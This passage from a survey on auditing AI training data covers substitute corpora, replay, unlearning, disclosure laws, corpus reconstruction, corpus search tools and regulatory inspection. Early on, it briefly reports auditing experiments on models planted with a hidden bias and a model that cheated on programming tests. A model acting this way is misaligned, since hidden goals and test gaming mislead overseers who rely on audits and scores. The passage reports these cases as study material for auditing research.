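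Pythia was trained on the Pile, so Cho and colleagues could have used it to test whether a model's real training data gives more stable features than a substitute. But their stability results for Pythia compare only text it generated with the instruction datasets. They do report a hint that real data might help. They counted "fake" features, which respond to random strings of tokens, and found fewer with generated text than with web text in five of seven models. The exceptions were the two Pythia models, perhaps because the web text was so similar to their training data.

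Even a good feature is useful only if the auditor understands it. The AuditBench auditor used autoencoders that the company Goodfire had released for the original Llama model, and overall they provided little benefit. On one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, they raised the auditor's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8, but it succeeded in 14 or 15 with each of three other tools. On another model, which cheated on programming tests, the features pointed clearly to the format of such tests, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about coding.

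### Benchmark evaluation

When the concern is that a knowledge test is contaminated, an open corpus can't substitute for a closed model's training data, because finding the test's questions in that corpus doesn't show whether the model trained on them. The auditor can replace the questions instead.

Tests of behaviour depend on training data in a different way, because a model may misbehave only in circumstances set by its training data. In Egler and colleagues' trials, the standard test of 330 harmful requests, used alone, detected 19.4% of harmful models at a 1% false-positive rate. An auditor has to see the training data or guess what was in it to test a model in the circumstances where it misbehaves.

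### Continued pretraining

If a law firm continues pretraining a general model on legal text, the model may get worse at other tasks. Developers limit this forgetting with replay, which means mixing some of the old data into the new. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reports that replay significantly reduced forgetting even when only 1% of the training text was old, although a bigger change of subject or language required more old text.

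Someone who doesn't have the old data can sample text from open corpora instead. *Reading the News* (2026), a paper on adapting models to Swedish journalism, lists this as the usual practice and notes that better substitutes lead to larger gains in the new domain.

In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted several models to German, using text from Nvidia's Nemotron pretraining corpus for replay. This text is original data for Nvidia's own Nemotron models, but a substitute for the Qwen3.5 models, whose pretraining data is not public. The table compares training without replay to training in which 32% of the text was replay. Lower numbers mean less forgetting.

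| Model | Replay data | Rise in loss on general text, without → with replay | Drop in test performance, without → with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 30B | Original | 0.437 → 0.130 | 0.050 → 0.023 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Substitute | 0.419 → 0.019 | 0.108 → 0.039 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Substitute | 0.483 → 0.027 | 0.091 → 0.044 |

The substitute probably protects a model's abilities about as well as the original data does. It reduced the drop in test performance by 64% and 52%, compared with 54% for the original data. The substitute also prevented about 95% of the rise in loss, compared with 70% for the original data (Nemotron), but the loss figures probably exaggerate how much it protects. These are single runs on different models, so small differences mean little.

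Thede and colleagues offer an explanation for the misleading loss. Let Δ be the change in the model's weights during continued pretraining. At the start, the model has learned about as much as it can from its own pretraining data, so a small change in the weights has almost no first-order effect on its loss on that data. The average rise in loss is approximately ½Δᵀ*H*Δ, where *H* describes how sharply the loss curves upward around the starting weights. A substitute corpus adds another term, *g*ᵀΔ, where *g* is the slope of the loss on that corpus at the start. If the model is getting better at predicting the substitute, this term is negative and can offset a rise in loss due to forgetting. Anyone who uses substitute data should therefore check for forgetting with tests of the abilities they want to keep.

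A corpus may not be needed at all. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes a model pretrained on educational web text and then fine-tuned on mathematics. The researchers eliminated forgetting by also training the model to keep its predictions unchanged on text it had generated itself. They also found that forgetting depends on the learning rate used in pretraining, which an outsider may not know.

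### Unlearning

Unlearning methods adjust a model's weights to make it worse on a "forget set", which represents what it should lose, without making it worse on a "retain set", which represents what it should keep. If the aim is to remove knowledge of a subject, the forget set doesn't have to come from the training data.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, compared several forget sets for removing hazardous knowledge from two open-weight models with three unlearning methods. One was a collection of documents that experts had chosen. Another was a synthetic textbook, which a language model wrote after being given only the name of the subject. The researchers scored each result by adding half the percentage fall on a test of the hazardous subject to half the percentage change, usually negative, on tests of general ability. Averaging their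 scores over the six combinations of model and method gives the following:

| Forget set | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by experts | 22.4 | 15.0 |
| Synthetic textbook | 17.8 | 17.3 |
| Relevant passages from public corpora | 14.5 | 7.4 |
| Synthetic list of key facts | 8.7 | 14.1 |

Zhu and colleagues call the synthetic textbook comparable to the experts' documents. That is fair for cybersecurity, where the textbook's small lead comes from one run in which the experts' set nearly destroyed the model's ability to do mathematics. But the description is too favorable to the textbook for biosecurity, since the experts' set did better in five of the six combinations. With one method, the experts' set cut Llama 3's score on the hazardous test from 71% to 28%, while the textbook cut it only to 49%.

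The passages from public corpora are probably the most similar to real pretraining data, yet they did worse than the textbook on both subjects. The researchers also tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter novels, and a synthetic textbook about the novels worked better than excerpts from them. The researchers attribute much of the textbook's success to its variety.

Removing a particular item, such as one patient's record, is different because whoever does it must know what the item contains. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) presents a way to generate forget sets for single items as well as for whole subjects, but it tests single items on a benchmark, where the researchers know what the model should forget.

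Checking the result of unlearning is harder still. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes the goal as making a model behave, on the material it should forget, like a model trained without that material. A low score on a quiz doesn't establish this, because a model that had never trained on the Harry Potter novels might still answer some questions about them from film reviews. A score no better than guessing could therefore mean that the unlearning removed too much. The direct test is to train a model without the novels and give it the same quiz. *From Domains to Instances* suggests that safety-critical subjects may need retrained models as a reference.

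## What developers' documentation discloses

The easiest way to learn how a developer trained a model is to read what it has published, but developers publish little about how they trained most commercial models.

### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their flagship models. It uses 100 one-point indicators, 20 of which concern training data. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then correct their reports or disclose more, which raised their scores by an average of 9.7 points.

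The average final score was 40.7, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Part of the drop since 2024 comes from changes to the index. Fifty-five of the indicators were new, nine were unchanged, and the researchers made several of the rest stricter. Half as many companies submitted reports as in the year before. On this harder index, six companies scored lower than in 2024, including Meta, which lost 29 points, and Mistral, which lost 37.

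Comparisons within 2025 are safer. Companies scored lowest that year on the properties of their training data, earning 15% of the available points. The five indicators in this group cover the data's size, languages and subject areas, whether any outside organisation has access to it, and whether outsiders could replicate it. Eight companies earned nothing, while IBM earned full marks and received half of all the points awarded in this group.

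Companies did somewhat better on how they acquired their data, earning 31% of the points. AI21 Labs earned 92% for acquisition and nothing for properties, so a reader could learn a lot about how the company got its data but not how much it had or in which languages.

None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported results. The hospital's auditor, who needs to know whether a developer trained on the examination questions, would not have found a full answer in their documents.

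Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits and competition discourage disclosure, but say these pressures can't explain why IBM earned every point for the resources behind its model while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. They attribute much of the difference to choice. That seems right, but IBM sells mainly to businesses, so its example doesn't show how much the same disclosures would hurt a company competing to have the most capable model.

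### What later releases leave out

A developer that documents one model well may not do the same for the next. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) applied the index's 24 indicators that bear on pretraining to 41 entries from 17 model families. Each entry is a release or a group of variants that share documentation. Of the 41, 27 are open-weight, and 14 also come with training code and either data or the information needed to obtain it. ChatGPT proposed the scores, and both researchers checked every one against the documents.

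The open-weight entries averaged 5.2 points out of 24, and none scored above 10. The more open entries averaged 16.1, and none scored below 14. Some of this gap follows from how the groups are defined, since releasing data and code earns points.

Islam and Zaman then compared each release with the next in the same family. Scores fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. In total, later releases lost credit for an indicator 38 times and gained it 28 times.

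| Family | Developer | Scores of successive entries, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta | 10, 6, 8 |
| Falcon | Technology Innovation Institute | 10, 4, 7, 6 |
| Phi | Microsoft | 5, 9, 7, 3 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 5, 3, 3, 5 |
| Gemma | Google | 5, 5, 4 |
| Olmo | Allen Institute for AI | 15, 17, 17 |

Documentation for the Llama models shows what kind of information developers have stopped disclosing. For the first Llama, Meta named its seven sources and gave the share of each: 67% from Common Crawl, 15% from C4 (a cleaned web corpus), 4.5% each from GitHub, Wikipedia and books, 2.5% from arXiv and 2% from Stack Exchange. For Llama 2, it said only that the data was a new mix of publicly available sources. For Llama 3.1, it gave shares again, but for broad categories: 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual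 text. Meta also described its filtering of the Llama 3.1 data in detail, so the score partly recovered, but it still disclosed less about which websites or datasets the model had learned from than it had for the first Llama.

A score can stay the same while the items that earn credit change. Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17, but Olmo 3 gained credit for crawling, subject areas and hardware, and lost credit for the computing power used, the computing provider and the models it was derived from.

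These counts probably exaggerate the decline. Islam and Zaman gave a release credit for earlier documentation only if its developer explicitly said that it still applied. They also scored every release as it stood in 2026, which gave developers of older models more time to add material. A developer could therefore lose a point without withdrawing a document or changing its practice. The loss still reflects a real problem for someone auditing the new model, who can't tell whether the old description holds.

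Developers often leave out the facts an auditor most needs. All 41 entries describe the stages of pretraining, and 37 give the amount of data, but only two give the mix of languages and only three give the mix of subject areas. None of the 14 more open entries met the requirement on languages, although anyone with their data could work out the mix.

No entry earned credit for outside access to the data or for reporting its overlap with tests, but these zeros understate what some developers disclosed. To earn credit for outside access, a developer must name an independent organisation that has the data, which is presumably why even models with downloadable corpora failed. To earn credit for overlap, a developer must give a figure for every capability test it reports. Meta scored zero because it published overlap figures for Llama 3.1 on key benchmarks but not on all of them. Those figures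 would still be useful to an auditor interested in one of the benchmarks they cover.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they trained on. The requirement took effect in August 2025, but developers have two more years to comply for models that were already on the market by then. The European Commission has issued a three-part template for the summary.

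Under general information, the developer gives the kinds of media and content in the data and the approximate amount of each. It reports the amount of text in one of only three bands, and the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Under data sources, the developer names the large public datasets it used, says whether it licensed data from rights holders, names its web crawlers, and describes its use of customers' data and synthetic data. It must also list the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, by amount of content taken, though small companies can list fewer. In the last part, the developer describes how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and how it removed illegal content.

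Early compliance was poor among the largest companies. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, reported in March that they had found five summaries. They failed the one for Microsoft's Phi and passed the other four, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, which got top marks throughout. They found none from any leading developer, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. The extra time allowed for older models excuses some of the missing summaries, but all three companies had released newer models by then.

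Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small research teams can write such a summary, rich companies can too. This is true of the labour involved, but a small team working with open data has few secrets to protect and less to fear from lawsuits.

The Commission could not enforce the duty until August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

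California's AB 2013, a law that took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that covers 12 items. Five describe the contents: the number of data points (which can be given as a range), their types, and whether they include copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate consumer information. Three concern origins: the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether it used synthetic data. The other four cover how the datasets serve the system's purpose, how and why the developer cleaned or modified them, when it collected the data, and when it first used them.

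*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how legislators weakened the bill. After objections from industry, they replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary", allowed ranges in place of exact numbers, and limited the law to generative AI.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all posted documents in response. OpenAI's is short and names sources including public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google's is about as brief and covers all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, so an auditor examining one Google model would learn almost nothing from it. Anthropic's is the most detailed of the three and includes some information about how the company acquired and processed its data.

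### xAI's challenge and the trade-secret argument

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, the company claims that the law unconstitutionally compels speech, takes its property without compensation and is too vague. The property in question is its "fiercely protected" trade secrets, as Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports.

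On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes his reasoning that the law probably compels only commercial speech, because it gives people information they need to choose between competing models. Governments have more freedom to regulate commercial speech. The ruling doesn't finally decide whether the law is constitutional.

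xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. The court heard arguments on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, describes the judges as apparently sceptical of xAI's case and says they cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Ten days later the court had still not published a decision, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

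Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) support California in the case. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, they respond to the trade-secret argument by saying that the law doesn't demand source code, weights or proprietary secrets. They compare the summary to the ingredient list on packaged food, which doesn't give away the recipe.

This is a good answer to xAI, but it implies that the summaries contain little. A summary too general to help competitors will often not help auditors either. Some facts about training data probably are valuable secrets, such as the exact proportions of a mixture that a developer found through many trial runs. Other facts, such as the share of a benchmark's questions that appear in the training data, would help auditors a great deal and competitors hardly at all. AB 2013 doesn't require developers to disclose that share.

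That omission also weakens an argument on California's side. A group of AI researchers and two non-profit organisations told the court that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its training data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). They list benchmark contamination among the problems that undisclosed data can hide. But a developer could answer all 12 of California's questions truthfully and still hide contamination.

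### What a summary can establish

Neither law asks for much information about any of the four things one may want to know about a model's training.

| | EU summary | California summary | What a reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Large public datasets and most-scraped domains | Sources or owners of datasets | Whether a given item survived filtering |
| Composition | Kinds of content, with size bands | Types and approximate number of data points | The share of each source |
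| Influence | Nothing | Nothing | How the model would differ without some of the data |
| Process | Crawlers, copyright opt-outs, removal of illegal content | Purposes of the datasets and of the cleaning, dates | Filtering thresholds, rejected mixtures, order of training |

The EU's list of domains comes closest to showing whether particular material was in the training data. If the list includes a website that publishes medical examination questions, the hospital's auditor has good reason to suspect contamination. The auditor learns little if the website is missing, because the questions may still have come from a small site outside the top 10% or from a public dataset.

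Shen and colleagues call this mismatch between a law's aims and its requirements the specification gap. They distinguish documents that describe the data from access to the data itself, which can mean being able to ask whether it contains a particular item, seeing a sample, or seeing the whole dataset. People who want to know whether a developer trained on their personal information need at least to be able to ask whether the data contains it, and no current policy lets them. An auditor checking whether the data represents some group of people needs a large random sample or the whole dataset.

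They consider a description of the data processing the minimum that could assure a reader that the training data doesn't overlap with benchmarks. Whether it does so depends on how specific the description is. The K2 Team could truthfully say it had decontaminated its data, although it did so for only 18 benchmarks. An auditor with a list of those benchmarks and the rule for deciding what counted as a match would know which scores to distrust.

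Even a specific description may be false. Shen and colleagues use nutrition labels, which inspired many proposals for AI transparency, to illustrate what they call the enforcement gap. When the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random in 1994, it found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, and it later stopped checking labels this way. A laboratory can at least buy the food and measure the vitamins, but someone with only a finished model has no comparable way to check how many documents the developer used or whether their authors consented.

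California's law also gives developers little reason to be frank. It names no agency to enforce it. The state's attorney general can probably sue under a general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and private parties would have to show that they lost money because of the failure to disclose. But a developer that admits to using copyrighted books may face a much larger claim for infringement.

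True and specific information may still change nothing, which Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. Customers can't switch to a model with better data practices if every good model has similar practices. Companies may also over-report to be safe. After the US began requiring labels to disclose sesame, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because a company is less likely to be punished for listing too much than too little. Google's statement that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material similarly protects the company, but copyright holders can't learn anything from it about their own work.

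Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that more detail of the same kind would not fix this, because summaries describe what is in a dataset but not why. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own web crawlers, and outsiders don't know how these find pages or which they collect first. Research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites belonging to institutions. Orr adds that documentation usually presents dataset creation as a tidy sequence of steps, although in practice developers improvise and revise.

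Orr overstates the point slightly, since California does ask developers why they chose and cleaned their datasets. But "to improve quality" would probably be an acceptable answer. Readers know what "quality" meant for Olmo 3 only because the team published the details of its classifier.

Documentation is still the main source for some facts about the development process, such as why the K2 Team chose its data mixture. To learn a developer's reasons, a researcher has to read the developer's account of them or question its staff.

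No summary reports how the training data influenced the model, and developers could rarely report this even if they wanted to. They know what they trained on, but they seldom train the same model twice to see what a portion of the data contributed.

### Whether a description is enough to rebuild a corpus

An outsider with a good enough description of the training data might be able to assemble a similar dataset and study it or train a model on it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, relied on this possibility when it defined open-source AI in October 2024. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition lets a developer withhold the training data if it gives enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. That information must include a complete description of how the developer obtained,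 selected and processed the data, and lists of all the data that other people can get, free or for a fee, with directions for getting it.

The Initiative argued that developers often can't lawfully share their data. A hospital may be able to train a model on patients' records but not publish them, and laws on redistributing copyrighted text vary between countries. Requiring developers to release the data would limit open-source AI to models trained on data that anyone may copy. Defenders also point out that people can fine-tune a model without the original data.

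Critics such as the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports open-source projects, reply that open source has always meant the freedom to study and change a whole program, which for a model requires the data. If some of the data is private, even a skilled outsider cannot rebuild the model from a description of the data.

Both sides have a point, because whether someone needs the original training data depends on what they want to do. The experiments with substitute text for continued pretraining suggest that people can often adapt a model without its data. But no "equivalent" dataset can show whether a patient's record was in the original.

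Islam and Zaman's replicability indicator uses the definition's two requirements that developers list obtainable data. All 14 of their more open entries met it, and none of the 27 open-weight entries did. They checked the documentation and did not try to rebuild anything. Others have tried, including with models whose developers published much less than the definition requires.

**RedPajama.** Although the first Llama failed the replicability indicator, Meta's table of seven sources was unusually informative. In 2023, a group led by the company Together used it to build RedPajama, an open dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. The group estimated the original at 1.25 trillion. The amounts of most sources were similar:

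| Source | RedPajama, billions of tokens | Estimate for Llama, billions of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 878 | 852 |
| C4 | 175 | 190 |
| GitHub | 59 | 100 |
| Books | 26 | 25 |
| arXiv | 28 | 33 |
| Wikipedia | 24 | 25 |
| Stack Exchange | 20 | 27 |

The documents in RedPajama and in Llama's training data must have differed considerably. Meta said that it used five snapshots of Common Crawl from 2017 to 2020, but not which ones. The RedPajama group chose five from 2019 to 2023, at least three of which are too recent to have been in Llama's data. These snapshots supply over 70% of RedPajama. Meta also described its quality filter, a classifier that favoured pages resembling those cited in Wikipedia, but not in enough detail for anyone to copy its decisions page by page.

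The group trained a model with about 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens of this data, matching the size and token count of Meta's smallest Llama. The model scored roughly four points lower than Llama on a broad set of tests. The developers suspected that part of the gap came from the lower-precision arithmetic their older hardware required. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of differences in data from those of differences in training, and an outsider who rebuilds both from a description will usually have the same problem.

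A rebuilt corpus can also lose data after its release. RedPajama's distributors withdrew its books section after complaints of copyright infringement, so people who follow the same description today can't rebuild the same corpus.

OpenAI's CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with captions, is a harder case because OpenAI did not name the sources of its training data. It released the weights and said it had collected 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. It had searched for captions containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, mostly taken from Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each.

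LAION, a German non-profit organisation, gathered images and captions from Common Crawl, used CLIP itself to score how well each pair matched, and discarded the poor matches, leaving about 400 million pairs. The OpenCLIP project then trained models on this dataset and tested them on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, without training them on ImageNet's own examples. Its version of a mid-sized CLIP model got about 67% accuracy, compared with 68.3% for the original, and a larger version got about 73%, compared with 75.5%.

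These results are close, but they don't show that OpenAI's description was sufficient, because LAION used the trained CLIP model to filter its data. LAION's dataset therefore favours image-text pairs that CLIP already handled well. Nobody could have used this method if OpenAI had kept CLIP's weights and scores private.

MetaCLIP, a project led by researchers at Meta, rebuilt CLIP's training data from OpenAI's description. The team first recreated the list of 500,000 words and phrases. OpenAI hadn't published some of the cut-offs, so the team chose values that brought the total to 500,000. It then searched Common Crawl for images with matching captions and, as OpenAI had, limited the number for each entry. Trained on 400 million image-caption pairs with the same settings as CLIP, its mid-sized model reached 70.8% on ImageNet, 2.5 points above the original CLIP model.

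So a paragraph or two about method was enough to build a dataset at least as useful as OpenAI's for this purpose. The higher score shows that MetaCLIP's data is not an exact reconstruction of CLIP's. The two datasets may contain quite different images, and the models trained on them may fail on different inputs. A researcher could use MetaCLIP's dataset to study how balancing captions affects a model of this type, but a photographer could not use it to find out whether OpenAI had used her pictures.

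## Direct inspection of the training data

A photographer can find out whether a developer used her pictures by searching the developer's training dataset, and an auditor can look for exam questions in the same way. Neither has to train a model, but both need permission to see the data and a practical way to search it. They also have to trust that it is the data the developer used.

### Fully open models

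In 2023, the non-profit research group EleutherAI released Pythia, an early set of models for this kind of study. It has 16 models of between 70 million and 12 billion weights, all trained on versions of the Pile, with 154 checkpoints for each. EleutherAI also published the exact order in which the models read their data, so an outsider can look up which documents a model trained on between two checkpoints and test the model at both. The models are weak by today's standards, and EleutherAI did not train them to be assistants. The complete Pile has also become harder to get, because a Danish anti-piracy group had the dataset's collection of pirated books taken down later in 2023.

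More recent projects have released better models in similar detail:

| Model | Developer | What outsiders can inspect besides the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI | Data, code and checkpoints for every stage of training |
| Apertus | Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre | Scripts that rebuild the training data, training code, checkpoints |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | The mix of public datasets at each stage, training settings and code, checkpoints |
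| Marin | An open project led from Stanford | Data, code, checkpoints and a public record of experiments |

Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3's larger base model outperformed all other fully open base models when it was released, and that the version trained to reason at length is competitive with Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model. So outsiders can study the data behind a fairly capable model, although the strongest closed models are much better.

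These releases differ in what is easy to inspect. An inspector has to run Apertus's scripts to obtain its training text, which is a large job for 15 trillion tokens. Marin's developers propose each experiment in public before they run it and leave the results up whether or not it worked. This record is unusually good evidence of the development process, and Qin and colleagues complained that developers normally keep such information to themselves. Matching documents to checkpoints is easiest with Pythia and less reliable with Olmo 3's reconstructed mixes.

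Someone building a monitor may care more about post-training than about the web text used in pretraining. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists what was free to download in early October 2026. For Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 models of several sizes, this included a base model and separate checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, after preference tuning and at the end of post-training. The paper also lists Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute made by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1. A builder can inspect everything the Institute added to that model but not the data Meta used for pretraining.

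### Tracing an answer back to the corpus

A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 25,000 years to get through the training data of a model like Olmo 2. Inspectors therefore search instead of reading, and they have to decide what to search for. In *OLMoTrace* (2025), Liu, Blanton and colleagues describe a system that takes its search terms from the model's own answers. It has five steps:

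1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data. A stretch can't continue past a full stop or a line break, or cut a word in half, and the system ignores any stretch that lies inside a longer one.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To measure this, it multiplies together how common each token in the stretch is in the training data. The lowest products usually belong to long stretches with unusual words.
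3. It retrieves up to ten passages that contain each stretch. If there are more than ten, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and merges passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their wording matches the user's question and the model's answer taken together, using a standard formula from search engines.

Most of the computation is in the first step, which depends on an index called a suffix array. The index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there, so finding a phrase is like finding a word in a dictionary. A search can find the phrase by halving the list about 40 times, even if the list has trillions of entries.

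To find the longest match that starts at a given word, the system looks up the rest of the answer from that word onward. The corpus almost never contains all of that text, but one of the two entries on either side of where it would appear in the sorted index must share the longest opening with it. The system therefore needs only one lookup for each starting word, and it runs these lookups in parallel.

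For Olmo 2's 32-billion-weight assistant, the index covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens from all stages of training. Liu and colleagues tested the system on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens. It took 4.46 seconds per answer on one machine with 40 terabytes of fast disk and no graphics processors. Building such an index costs far less than training the model, but only someone with the full training data can build it.

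The documents it finds are often only partly relevant. When a language model rated their relevance from 0 to 3, the top-ranked document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50.

Even a highly relevant match doesn't show that the document influenced the answer. In one of the team's examples, Olmo correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Its working included the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, and the same line appeared word for word in the post-training data. The model may have learned the step from that document. But mathematicians write this calculation in much the same way, so a model that had learned the method from other examples would probably have produced the same line.

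A common phrase may occur in thousands of documents, so removing the one a search displays might not change the model's answer. Models sometimes complete a text correctly without having trained on it. A search for exact matches will also miss any document that taught the model an idea in different words. Liu and colleagues describe verbatim overlap as a rule of thumb for finding influential documents, but they warn against treating a match as a cause of the answer or as evidence that the answer is true.

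A match in the index shows that the text is in the training data. Because the index covers all the data, a failed search for an exact sentence also shows that the model never trained on it in that form.

Matching only exact wording is a serious weakness with program code, because people who copy code often rename its variables. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) compares OLMoTrace with another search method, HST, on snippets with renamed identifiers. OLMoTrace was better on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed identifier. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than HST on a measure of how near the top of the results the true source appears. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving short fragments that many unrelated files also contain.

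### The search of LAION-5B

One inspection of a public dataset led its owner to withdraw it. In 2022, LAION released LAION-5B, a dataset of about 5.85 billion links to web images, with captions. Stability AI and others trained image generators on parts of it. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that he had searched the dataset for images of child sexual abuse.

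Thiel could not lawfully collect and look through abuse images, so he started with entries that LAION's own software had scored as very likely to be unsafe and checked them against PhotoDNA, a system that recognises known abuse images by their digital fingerprints. He also looked for images similar to those he had found. Child-protection specialists in Canada, who may lawfully handle this material, helped verify the results. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed roughly 1,000 of them.

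LAION took the dataset down at once. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations. Around the same time, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator trained on LAION data, from its Hugging Face page. Runway did not explain why, and other people already had copies.

The suspected entries made up about one in 1.8 million. A regulator with only a random sample of 100,000 links would probably have seen none of them. Thiel found them because he had the whole dataset and a list of fingerprints to compare it with. His count is probably too low, because he would have missed many abuse images that weren't on any list.

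Thiel only had to establish that the images were in the dataset, because possessing them is illegal whatever their effect on a model. He thought that they probably had some influence, but that an image generator could also combine what it had learned separately about children and about sex. Someone deciding whether an existing model is safe to use would need to know more than whether its training data included such images.

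LAION was also exposed to this search because it had published its dataset. A company that trained on a similar web dataset but kept it private would have avoided the search.

### Inspection in courts and by regulators

Developers that don't publish their training data sometimes have to show it to the opposing side's experts in a lawsuit. In a California case brought by several authors, OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let the authors' side inspect training data at its San Francisco office. Visitors had to sign a confidentiality agreement and work on a computer with no internet connection, without phones or cameras.

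In a separate case in New York, OpenAI gave experts for *The New York Times* and other newspapers access to its data through virtual machines. The newspapers told the court they had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers erased the work on one of these machines. OpenAI recovered much of it, but without the original folders and many of the file names, so it could not reliably show where the newspapers' articles appeared in the data. OpenAI blamed a settings change the newspapers had requested. Neither side suggested that the erasure was deliberate, but the incident shows how much experts depend on a developer when they have to work on its computers.

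Plaintiffs' experts get far more information than any public summary offers, but courts usually order them to keep the data confidential, so the hospital's auditor would see only what reached a public filing or a ruling. A 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for example, disclosed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and had also bought and scanned printed ones. The ruling distinguishes between the library that the company kept and the selections it used for training, so a title's presence in the library does not prove that a model trained on it.

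The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document where their data came from, how they selected it, and how they checked it for unsuitable sources and biases. They must give this documentation to the European Commission on request. The Commission can also ask for any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, it can evaluate the model through an interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.

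For these models, the Act doesn't expressly give the Commission a right to the training data. Its power to request further information is probably broad enough to cover a sample, though a developer might dispute that. The rules for high-risk AI systems, such as certain medical devices, explicitly give national authorities full access to training datasets. But a company that builds a medical tool on someone else's foundation model may have only its own fine-tuning data to show them.

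### Developers who do not know their own data

Inspection by a regulator can also reveal how little a developer has examined its own training data. In October 2026, after a two-year supervision programme, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, announced that ten large developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had changed their practices or promised to. The ICO had chosen 11 companies for the programme based on their share of the UK market, their likelihood of breaking the law and their use of higher-risk datasets. It paused its work with the eleventh, xAI, when it opened a formal investigation into Grok.

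The ICO found that many developers don't understand well enough whether they trained on personal data, according to the National Law Review. They also have trouble responding to people who ask about their own information, because they can't easily find one person in such a large dataset. These companies trained their models from scratch and hold the data, but they may still be unable to tell whether a particular record is in it.

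Vague wording alone doesn't show that a company is ignorant of what its training data contains. TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's account of the findings, mentions companies telling the public that "training data may incidentally include personal data". A company might write this because it hasn't checked, or because its lawyers prefer not to admit anything more definite. The trouble with individual requests is stronger evidence, since a company that could search its data well would not have that trouble.

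The ICO is stricter about sensitive information, such as data on people's health or religion. TLT reports that the ICO considers developers likely to be processing such data unless they can demonstrate that their datasets contain none. Cen and Alur argued that this kind of presumption gives a company a reason to produce evidence, but the evidence may be hard to produce. According to Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI*, the ICO recognises that sensitive data can be embedded in training sets in ways that make it difficult to identify.

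Developers do not learn what is in their training data just by training a model on it. A team that collects billions of web pages with automatic filters has to search and sample them afterwards to find out what they contain, much as an outsider would. Its advantages are that it can do this at any time and knows which filters it ran.

### Traits that reading does not reveal

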